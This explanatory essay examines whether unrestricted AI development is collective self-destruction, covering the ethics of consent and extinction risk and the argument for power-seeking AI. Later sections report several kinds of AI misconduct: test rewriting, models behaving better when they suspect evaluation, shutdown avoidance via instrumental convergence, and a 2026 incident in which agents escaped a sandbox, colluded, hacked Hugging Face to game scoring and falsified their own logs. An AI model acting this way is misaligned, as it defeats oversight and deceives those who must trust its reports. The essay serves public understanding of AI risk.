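# Is unrestricted AI development collective self-destruction, and what would restraint require?

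## The question and the state of AI development in December 2026

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does mental work, such as writing, programming or planning. People worried that machines could end or displace humanity before such software existed. The novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would come to hold "the real supremacy over the world", and the computer scientist Alan Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines would at some stage take control. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could build a successor better than itself. This argument still recurs throughout the debate.

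The companies that build AI now raise this question themselves, though for a long time it was mostly a subject for essayists and science fiction. Anthropic, one of the largest, told prospective shareholders in September 2026 that AI might bring "catastrophic or existential risks" for humankind. That same month Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 percent, though he rated the risk from existing models as low.

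If people believe this and go on building, humanity can seem to be working knowingly toward its own end. Some critics of the industry hold exactly that. Others answer that people already live with lethal dangers, pandemics and nuclear war among them, and that advanced AI might handle those better than people do. The quarrel runs together three questions:

- Does unrestricted AI development endanger human survival?
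- Would having advanced AI lower the total danger that humanity faces?
- Could humanity hold back if it chose to?

Whether AI could destroy humanity, whether developing it raises the overall risk, and whether anyone can stop it are separate questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that superintelligence could destroy humanity, but also that getting it before other dangerous technologies arrive might lower the overall risk. Both can be true if superintelligence reduces other dangers by more than it adds. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, thinks that society could not currently prevent the creation of a superintelligence even if it wanted to, and that it should acquire that ability.

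### The basic terms

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a system would outdo the leading virologists at virology, the leading generals at strategy, and the top experts in nearly every other field of mental work. A program that can only play the board game Go is not superintelligent, even if it beats every human.

*From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 report from Google DeepMind, sets a higher threshold for superintelligence (ASI). It uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean roughly the general ability of one human being. ASI, in the blog sensemaker's summary of the definitions, begins where a system or a collective of systems outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts in almost every field. Because a collective counts, no single model has to be exceptionally intelligent. A Chinese account of the report, 新智元's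 *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), calculates that 1,000 running copies of a human-level model would become 100 million after five years if their number grew tenfold each year. If those copies pooled what they learned and thought a hundred times faster than people, together they would count as superintelligence, even if no copy were cleverer than a person. The tenfold yearly growth is an assumption, and the DeepMind researchers discuss six obstacles that could get in the way.

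In September 2026 President Donald Trump told US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In a US government document, the term may therefore refer only to an ordinary chatbot.

Alignment is the match between the goals an AI system pursues and the goals its developers and users intend. If a programmer asks an AI system to get a faulty program through its tests, an aligned system repairs the program, while a misaligned one might rewrite the tests so that the faulty program passes. Developers can cause this behavior unintentionally because they train models by rewarding results, and a model that cheats on the tests can earn the same reward as one that repairs the program. Misuse is a different problem, in which the model does what its user wants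 but the user's goal is harmful, as when a model helps someone with a biological weapon.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people, but humanity recovered, so it was not an existential catastrophe. An engineered pathogen that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe.

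Compute means the hardware and processing that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes from expensive data centers full of specialized chips. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models of the day, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The term doesn't cover a bank that builds a customer-service assistant on top of OpenAI's model.

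Recursive self-improvement is the modern name for Good's mechanism, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its more capable successors. A modest example is a model that writes and debugs the software for training the next model. People use the term for quite different degrees of AI involvement. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) applies it whenever AI systems contribute to later versions of themselves. *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reserves it for systems that can improve and replace themselves independently. A laboratory can therefore meet Faridi's definition while still being far from meeting Martin's.

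### What "unrestricted" means

Unrestricted development means building and deploying more capable AI with no binding outside limit on what companies build, how fast they build it, or what proof of safety they must give first. Promises that a company can withdraw and rules that it writes for itself do not count as binding outside limits.

By that standard, development in December 2026 is partly restricted. The European Union's AI Act gives makers of the most capable models legal duties, mainly to assess risks and report serious incidents, but it does not limit how capable a model may be. Companies also restrict some releases voluntarily. Zorz (2026) reports in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that Google first gave trusted cyber defenders a version of the model without the usual guardrails on hacking, while ordinary developers and consumers had to wait.

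In the United States, where most frontier developers are based, the main national arrangement is a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, which Trump and the heads of the leading companies signed on September 29, 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, bluntly summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its text leaves open whether its steps should one day become law.

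AI development is already subject to some rules, and hardly anyone argues that there should be none. But present law gives governments very few means to cap the capability of new models or the speed at which they improve. Current rules leave development much closer to unrestricted than to fully restricted, and the dispute is over whether that is acceptable.

### What the strongest models can do, and who builds them

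The biggest change since 2023 is that AI models can now work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by running programs and using other software. Early chatbots only answered questions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, describes the models of 2023 as too weak to work coherently as agents and incapable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He has an interest in how people see Anthropic's products, but the examples support his account.

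AI now writes most of Google's production code. An OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, according to a company post on the reading list of 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. Gemini 4 Argon finds and patches critical software flaws. Attackers can also use the skill of finding flaws, and in mid-2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People have also tried to use the models' knowledge of biology for harm. Martin cites an Anthropic report on users who asked its model, Claude, for help with research that could aid in building bioweapons.

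The signatories of the White House accord are roughly the main American players: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX) and Nvidia, which designs the chips that most of the others depend on. Smaller laboratories such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines also work at or near the frontier. The United States and China are the two most important states. The United States hosts all of these companies and, by Amodei's account, holds the lead. China is its chief rival, with developers such as DeepSeek. Europe has Mistral, in France, but no company of comparable weight.

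### How much of AI research AI now does

If AI only helps the people who build it, progress stays roughly as fast as people can manage. If it replaces them, each AI system could build a better one, as Good described, and capabilities might grow faster than anyone can check them. *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues' report of a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes observers as divided over which will happen. Some expect fully automated research and a rapid acceleration, while others see a mundane extension of the software tools that researchers have always used.

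The evidence from Google can support either reading. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, the company's assessors found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, but they also found that AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved. According to figures from the report given by The News International, AI produces over 75 percent of the laboratory's production code, and the share of code changes in which AI did roughly three quarters of the work rose from about 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September. Yet around 88 percent of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

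AI could write most of a laboratory's code without speeding up its research much, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose, for illustration, that coding takes 30 percent of the time in a research project, and the rest goes on choosing ideas, waiting for experiments to run and working out what the results mean. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 70 + 3 = 73 percent of its old time, so the work goes 1/0.73, or about 1.37, times as fast. Even instantaneous coding would raise that only to 1/0.70, or about 1.43. Larger gains would require AI to take over the other steps too.

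In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities. This is hard, though not impossible, to reconcile with the October finding. Kavukcuoglu may have meant the term in its weaker sense, in which AI assists with its successors. The report's figures also stop in September, and Google has released further Gemini 4 models since, so the figures may miss a more recent change. The contexts differed too, since the October finding appears in a chapter on losing control of AI, where a large speed-up would be bad news, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining why the company's releases now come faster, which is a success to take credit for. The published figures do not show which of these explanations is right.

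Amodei goes further than either, writing that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The claim covers the whole industry, but Google's October report is evidence against it for at least one large laboratory.

In August, Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, gave a more cautious description at a conference in Berkeley, according to a Chinese news report by 鲍, *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*. Sekhon said that full self-improvement, in which a model redesigns its own architecture and develops new models independently, was still far off, and that companies had a precursor to it, much as engineers once used steam engines to build better ones. At the same event, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, expected the full version in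 2027 or 2028. Their employers have a large financial stake in that forecast. Sekhon called self-improvement the core investment case for the industry's spending and admitted that revenue from AI did not yet justify that spending.

It seems safe to say that AI does most of the coding in at least one leading laboratory, that people still direct nearly all of that work, and that insiders disagree about how much faster AI development as a whole has become.

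### Calls for restraint, 2023 to 2026

- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months.
- **May 2023:** Hundreds of experts and executives sign a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that sets the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.
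- **October 2025:** Hundreds of public figures call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support.
- **2026, by September:** More than 1,350 employees of frontier developers, by 80,000 Hours' count, sign "Pacing the frontier", which asks the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, as Clark quotes it.
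- **Early September 2026:** Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigns and warns that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.
- **September 12–13, 2026:** Amodei calls for slower progress, and leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agree within a day, according to Martin.
- **September 29, 2026:** Trump and the heads of the leading American companies sign the voluntary White House accord.

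## What would count as collective self-destruction

Collective self-destruction can mean two things. In the strict sense, the members of a group decide together to die and then carry out the decision. In a looser sense, people knowingly do things that bring the group to an end, whether or not any of them wanted that result. Critics of AI development mostly have the looser sense in mind, and they include humanity's permanent disempowerment as well as its end. Disempowerment counts because people living under the permanent control of machines would have lost humanity's future, even if none of them died.

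A group destroys itself only if people in it cause its end and know what they are doing. An asteroid that killed everyone would not meet the first condition, and a plague from a laboratory whose staff had no reason to suspect any danger would not meet the second. It is harder to settle whether the people involved must also intend the end or agree to it. The table compares collective suicide with four other ways a group can die.

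| | Who acts | Who dies | What the actors know | What they intend | Who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective suicide | The whole group | The same group | That they will die | To die | Every member |
| Accident | Anyone | Anyone | Little or nothing of the danger | Something harmless | Nobody |
| Recklessness | Anyone | The actors, other people, or both | That death is a serious possibility | Something else, such as speed or profit | Rarely everyone at risk |
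| Homicide | One person or several | Other people | Varies | Varies, from murder to manslaughter | Normally not the victims |
| Outcome nobody chose | Many people, each a little | Possibly all of them | Their own step, seldom the sum | Ordinary private goals | Nobody, to the sum |

These descriptions can overlap because recklessness depends on what a person knows and intends, while homicide depends on who kills whom. A driver who kills a passenger by racing is guilty of both.

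### Four test cases

If a sect of a hundred adults votes on whether to end their lives together and all of them freely vote yes, the result is collective suicide in the full sense. If only eighty vote yes and they then kill everyone, including themselves, eighty people have died by suicide and twenty have been murdered. A majority may set taxes for a minority, but its vote cannot make the minority's deaths voluntary. Humanity could never unanimously consent to its own destruction, if only because about a quarter of people are children under fifteen.

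The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family in a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. If he jumped without asking, he would be risking his own life too. His willingness to do so might suggest he thinks the danger is small, but it would not give him the passengers' permission. If the car crashed, he would have destroyed himself and killed them. Calling this collective self-destruction would hide the fact that only the driver chose to jump.

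Häggström uses the taxi driver to discuss the leaders of AI companies. His example is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, deciding in August 2025 whether to release GPT-5. Unlike the driver, Altman had no reliable figure for the chance of catastrophe. Much more was at stake, both in the good the model might do and in the eight billion lives at risk. Altman had also asked few people or none, whereas the driver asked his passengers. Häggström thinks all of these differences strengthen the duty to hold back. The effect of the higher stakes is the least clear, since a larger benefit can sometimes justify a larger risk. OpenAI did release GPT-5 and no catastrophe followed, but that does not show the release was safe.

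A small group has taken this kind of decision before. As the Manhattan Project prepared the first nuclear explosion, there was some uncertainty about whether it would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three physicists studied the problem and found ignition very unlikely, though in their report, dated 1946, they still called further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead in July 1945. Had the atmosphere ignited, the people in charge of one secret project would have killed more than two billion others, most of whom had never heard of it. Häggström sees a similarity in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which the company judged the model "probably" not yet able to copy itself and gather resources unaided and called for further research.

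In the fourth case, no single actor chooses the overall risk. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, has said that he would accept an extinction risk of up to 2 percent from continued AI development, because AI might remove other dangers to humanity. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 35th. Thirty-five company boards that each approved one release, keeping to a limit that seemed reasonable, would together expose humanity to a worse than even chance of extinction.

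In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1972) saw this accumulation as typical of modern technology. The effects of many acts add up and change the situation later people face. He concluded that ignorance is no longer an excuse, because acting responsibly now includes taking the accumulated effects into account. By that standard, the thirty-five boards could no longer defend themselves by saying that nobody chose the outcome once someone had done the multiplication and told them the result.

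### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, heads the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023), published that April, he answered the objection that a pause would let China win. He wrote that the contest to build superintelligence was probably "a suicide race whose only winner is 'it'", meaning the AI, rather than an arms race.

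Tegmark's 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars* distinguishes an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either one crosses the finish line. Tegmark was arguing against the "entente" strategy, under which a coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly to gain an advantage over rivals such as China. Its supporters then included Amodei, who has since called for slower progress. Tegmark argues that developers are closer to building human-level AI than to knowing how to control it, and that an AI beyond anyone's control would be as dangerous to the country that built it as to that country's rivals.

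The argument therefore depends on whether the winner could keep control of its AI. If it could, the contest would be an ordinary arms race with a real prize. Tegmark acknowledges that the entente's supporters also think AI could take over, and that they differ from him only in expecting to prevent it. A commenter on the essay thought the main disagreement was instead over whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who fears a rival's victory almost as much as extinction might race even after accepting much of Tegmark's argument.

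Tegmark's phrase describes only how the race would end, because the racers want to win and expect to survive. The word "suicide" also applies at most to the racers. Nearly everyone who would die is outside the race, in the position of the taxi passengers.

### Whether humanity has a self to destroy

One objection is that humanity cannot destroy itself because it is not an agent. It has no common beliefs or plans, and no way of making decisions. On this view, "humanity is destroying itself" is a figure of speech. The phrase can also do harm, because blaming humanity as a whole lets particular companies and governments avoid responsibility.

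Theories of group agency offer a partial reply. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organized group can be an agent in its own right, with views that are not simply the sum of its members' views. Suppose a company has three directors and will release a model only if it is both safe and profitable. One director thinks it is both, another thinks it is safe but unprofitable, and the last thinks it is profitable but unsafe. Two of the three judge the model safe and two judge it profitable, yet two oppose the release. A company that followed the majority on every question would contradict itself, so it needs a procedure for reaching a consistent position. Because that position may differ from what most directors think on some point, it makes sense to call it the company's view.

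Companies and states pass this test, but humanity as a whole does not. Governments can negotiate at the United Nations, but no body forms a single position for eight billion people and acts on it. The theory therefore supports the objection about humanity, but it also shows that some groups within it can be fully responsible.

However, a group can destroy itself in the looser sense without being an agent, as long as its own members' acts bring about its end. For example, a town can burn down because its inhabitants are careless with fire, even if the town never decided anything.

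Unorganized people may also be to blame for staying unorganized. In a 1970 paper, the philosopher Virginia Held imagined strangers in a subway car who watch one passenger strangle another, when together they could easily stop it. Held argued that such a collection of people can be morally responsible for failing to act as a group when any reasonable person would see the need. Clark's view that society should acquire the ability to prevent superintelligence fits this argument well, because humanity would then be able to make a decision that it cannot yet make.

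Jonas reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. With modern technology, he wrote, it is "the aggregate, not the individual doer or deed" that matters, so he addressed his new ethical rule to public policy rather than private conduct. The duty therefore falls on policymakers, but they are poorly placed to meet it in the case of AI because public policy is mostly national and the danger crosses borders.

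### Who would have to agree

If the passengers had agreed to the jump, the driver would have wronged them less, or not at all. Häggström therefore asks whether AI companies need the consent of the people they put at risk. In medicine, a doctor explains the dangers of an operation and the patient may refuse. Applying that rule to a technology that affects everyone creates a dilemma, which Häggström takes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Giving every person a veto would in effect forbid all projects that affect large numbers of people. If only one in a thousand of the world's eight billion people opposed a project, it would still face eight million vetoes. But if individuals have no veto, they cannot opt out, and Hansson thinks "informed consent" is then the wrong term.

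Häggström concludes that the standard should be collective rather than individual consent. In the 2025 paper, this means elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters understand it. His 2026 essay *Full speed ahead!* proposes that developers obtain consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and the essay criticizes him for never mentioning consent. The October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence set a similar condition.

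Majority consent also has problems. The outvoted minority would still face a danger it had refused, as the sect's twenty dissenters did. Voters could hardly be well informed about the odds when experts disagree widely about them. And a rule that requires consent for building AI but not for delaying it favors people who can wait over those dying of diseases that AI might help cure. These problems are reasons to doubt that any vote could settle the matter completely, but they do not excuse developers from asking for consent.

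No one has held such a vote, so opinion polls are the closest available evidence. All of the recent ones here come from the United States:

- Over half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI, according to a study that Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported on October 30.
- In an AP-NORC poll of US adults, 64 percent said that AI is developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow", as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. About eight in ten called it "extremely" or "very" important that the government ensure AI stays under human control. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.
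- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 percent concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86 percent in favor of independent safety standards for AI companies.
- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not to stop it.

The question about superintelligence bears most directly on consent, and a majority of respondents were opposed. A larger majority wanted AI kept under human control, which suggests that many people want safeguards but not a ban. Questions about pace are weaker evidence, because people can think AI is moving too fast for reasons unrelated to survival. For example, Ortutay and Sanders quote a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry is losing work to self-driving trucks. The Quinnipiac respondents were also much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about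 AI itself threatening humans.

Americans are also only about 4 percent of the world's population, so these polls cannot show what Häggström's global majority would say. But they make it hard to argue that the public has silently agreed to the risk, because a majority of voters in the country where most frontier developers are based opposes what several of those developers are trying to build.

### Whether agreement would be enough

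Jonas thought it would be wrong for humanity to end itself, even if everyone agreed to it. He argued in 1972 that earlier ethics took human existence for granted because people could harm their neighbors or ruin a city, but could not end the species or upset nature as a whole. Modern technology has effects that spread across the globe, accumulate and cannot be undone. Humanity's continued existence now depends on what people do, so they can have a duty to protect it.

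Jonas did not think older moral rules could supply a duty to keep humanity going. Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative tells people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow, and Jonas read it as a test of consistency. A person can wish without contradiction for a happy present followed by the end of humanity, so Jonas proposed a new imperative: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." He reasoned that duties exist only if there are beings who can have them. Whoever ends humanity removes, as far as anyone knows, the only creatures capable of right and wrong.

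Jonas puts the rule more starkly in his book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979. In a sentence quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *technology philosophy and faith*, he forbids making "the existence or essence of man as a whole" into "a stake in the hazards of action". He allows that a person's right to end his or her own life is open to argument and sometimes has to be conceded, but he denies that humanity ever has that right. He holds that humanity's duty to exist, unlike an individual's duty to go on living, does not depend on circumstances. Even a unanimous vote would not remove that duty, and the people with most to lose could not take part in the vote. "The non-existent has no lobby", Jonas wrote in 1972, "and the unborn are powerless."

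The argument's foundation is its weakest part. Jonas said in 1972 that the duty's ultimate grounding "can only be metaphysical", and admitted to being stuck because ethics needs a basis that modern science has eroded. In the later book, he tried to find that basis in nature. Every living thing strives to go on living, which Jonas took as a sign that existence is better than nonexistence. He modeled the duty toward people who can offer nothing in return on parents' care for a helpless child. This will not convince a reader who denies that facts about living things can create duties.

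The word "never" causes a practical problem as well. Häggström points out that even crossing a street carries a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. A literal ban on staking humanity's existence would therefore forbid as much as a universal veto. The ban needs a threshold, and people differ over where to set it. Aaronson sets his at 2 percent. Häggström gives no figure, but says his is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

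Jonas's rule is also easier to apply when the alternative to a gamble is safe. He opposed the belief that people must improve the human condition whatever the consequences. Someone who risked extinction to make humanity richer would clearly break his rule. But if Bostrom is right that superintelligence might lower the overall risk, refusing to build it would be a gamble too.

### What extinction would take away

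The simplest reason extinction would be bad is that it would kill more than eight billion people, and nearly every moral view accepts this. Philosophers disagree about whether anything else would be lost. Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people would say the difference between peace and the first war is greater. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second prevents all the generations that might have followed.

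How much future generations count affects how large a risk seems acceptable. Häggström gives the example of a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. If only people alive now count, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths. It rises to 10 billion if we add the 10¹⁶ people who could still live on Earth by Bostrom's cautious estimate. Häggström distrusts calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous numbers, and thinks there is no need to bring in future generations when AI may kill people alive today.

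Others give possible future people no weight. On a person-affecting view, a choice is judged by its effects on people who would exist whatever was chosen, so nothing would be wrong if everyone freely decided to have no children and humanity died out peacefully. A few philosophers think a world without humans would be better, though most of them still condemn killing people to bring it about. An AI that killed everyone against their will would be a catastrophe on all of these views.

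Some people in the AI world would nevertheless welcome machines as humanity's successors. *The Hopium Wars* quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, asking "Why shouldn't those who are the smartest become powerful?" It also quotes Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, a movement for faster technological progress, as saying he has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". They see AI as the next stage of evolution and its takeover as a kind of inheritance. If they are right, the end of the human species need not be the end of everything valuable about its future. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill already use the word "human" to include any descendants of comparable moral status, even non-biological ones.

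Tegmark replies that nobody should assume the heirs would be worthy. The range of possible minds is vast, and an AI that people stumbled into building might lack consciousness and compassion, which would leave nobody to enjoy the inheritance. Tegmark also argues that all of humanity should have a say in its future, and predicts that a global referendum would disappoint supporters of replacement.

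Even a worthy successor would not make up for the deaths of the people it replaced. An inheritance normally passes on after a natural death or as a gift, and an heir's intelligence does not excuse killing a parent. Replacement would be easier to defend if it were gradual and people agreed to it. A developer who set out to replace humanity without that agreement would be intending to end humanity and imposing that end on everyone else, which would be much closer to homicide than to suicide.

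### The sense that fits AI

Suppose AI development on its present course has a serious chance of ending humanity. Calling this collective suicide would be wrong, because hardly anyone intends the result and nobody has obtained the agreement of those who would die. Calling it an accident would also be wrong, because the danger is public knowledge and Anthropic has described it to its own investors.

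The people who direct the frontier developers are best described as reckless if they believe the danger is serious and carry on anyway. Like the taxi driver, they are reckless even though they also risk their own lives. Those who sincerely think the danger is negligible are at worst negligent. Competition also makes the outcome partly one that nobody chose, since each company may prefer a slower pace but fear falling behind. That makes their conduct easier to understand, but it doesn't mean they are unaware of where the race might lead.

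Governments that know of the danger and could limit it share the responsibility, and voters and customers share it to a much smaller extent. Most of the people who would die, such as children in countries without an AI industry, bear no responsibility.

Humanity would then be destroying itself only in the looser sense. It would end because of what some people knowingly did and others knowingly allowed, while most had no say.

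## The argument that unrestricted AI development threatens human survival

Whether the people building AI are reckless depends on whether the danger is real. The argument that it is real has five premises:

1. People can build superintelligence, perhaps soon.
2. Present methods do not reliably give an AI system the goals its developers intend.
3. Many different goals give a system a reason to gain power and resist correction.
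4. A superintelligent system that did this could defeat human opposition.
5. Without restraint, someone will deploy such a system before anyone has solved the problem in premise 2.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California non-profit, defend the strong version of the argument. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends a more moderate version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which assigns a probability to each step of the argument and concludes that catastrophe is far from certain.

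### Whether people can build superintelligence, and how soon

The human brain is a physical object that runs on about 20 watts, so intelligence needs nothing beyond ordinary physics. A data center can be much larger than a brain, which has to fit inside a skull, and a company can run thousands of copies of a trained model day and night.

How soon superintelligence arrives depends largely on recursive self-improvement. Suppose AI does all the research and takes twelve months to double its own ability. It can then work twice as fast, but the next doubling may need more work because the easy ideas are gone. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. Infinitely many such doublings would fit into four years, so in practice progress would speed up until it hit a physical limit. If each doubling needs three times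 as much work, the second takes eighteen months and the third twenty-seven, so progress slows down even though AI is doing all the research.

Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gathers the best evidence for acceleration. Anthropic's researchers estimated that the model Claude Mythos Preview made them roughly four times as productive, though they probably overestimated. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, it beat human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. In May 2026 Clark estimated a 60 percent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

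Skeptics answer that however clever the researcher, experiments still use scarce computing time and chip factories still take years to build. Google's October finding fits this view. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). University researchers were more doubtful about explosive growth than researchers at frontier developers, who see the newest systems first but also profit from the belief that such growth is coming.

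However, the premise does not depend on an intelligence explosion. If superintelligence takes thirty years rather than three, the argument still applies, but people have much more time to solve the problem in premise 2.

### Why training may not produce the intended goals

Developers train a model by having a computer repeatedly adjust the billions of numbers that make it up, in whatever direction improves its score, rather than by writing goals into it. They can see the score, but they cannot yet reliably determine the model's goals from the numbers. Models with different goals can also behave the same way in training and then behave differently when circumstances change.

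In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI agent on a video game in which it had to reach a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. It was still skilled at the game, but it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

Yudkowsky and Soares see the same pattern in human evolution. Natural selection favored whatever helped people pass on their genes, yet people invented contraception so they could enjoy sex without having children. They expect a superintelligence's goals to be just as far from the ones its developers rewarded.

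But unlike evolution, developers have foresight and can choose the training data, examine the model and retrain it. A language model also learns from human writing and understands instructions far better than a game-playing agent does. If asked to get the coin, it would know what the user meant. This is a serious objection, and the good behavior of most chatbots supports it. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that understanding a goal is different from having it, just as a con artist can understand honesty without being honest.

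The practical question is how far good behavior learned in training carries over to new situations. Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They taught two OpenAI models a set of principles against covert action, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding information, then ran 26 kinds of test that differed from the training. One model, o3, reduced its rate of covert action from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. The training carried over well, but the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and they behaved better when they thought so. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes the situation is real.

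These were 2025 models in artificial situations, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often today's models misbehave in ordinary use. A remaining failure rate of 0.4 percent might be acceptable in a chatbot, but not in a superintelligence if a single failure could be final, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

### Why many goals favor gaining power

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are also useful for almost any goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

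Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized the idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simplified case, a system can end in any of ten outcomes. One is being off, and the system can reach the other nine only by staying on. If each outcome is equally likely to be the one its goal favors, there is a nine in ten chance that the goal gives it a reason to avoid shutdown.

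Critics point out that developers don't pick an AI's goals at random. They can reward systems for accepting correction and set narrow tasks, such as finishing a report by noon within a fixed budget. A system with such a task has little reason to seek world domination. Proponents of the argument reply that customers want agents that keep going on long tasks and find ways around obstacles, and an agent trained to do that may treat safety rules as obstacles too.

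Many AI experts have never considered this argument. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them and found that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. This could be because learning the argument makes people worry, or because people who already worry read about it.

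### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, which provides evidence on both goals and power. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills and had switched off certain safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents also attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure and used login details that other organizations had left exposed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

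OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had contacted each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Errors in the test had made many agents' tasks impossible, and these agents started looking for ways to trick the scoring program. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognized the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsified parts.

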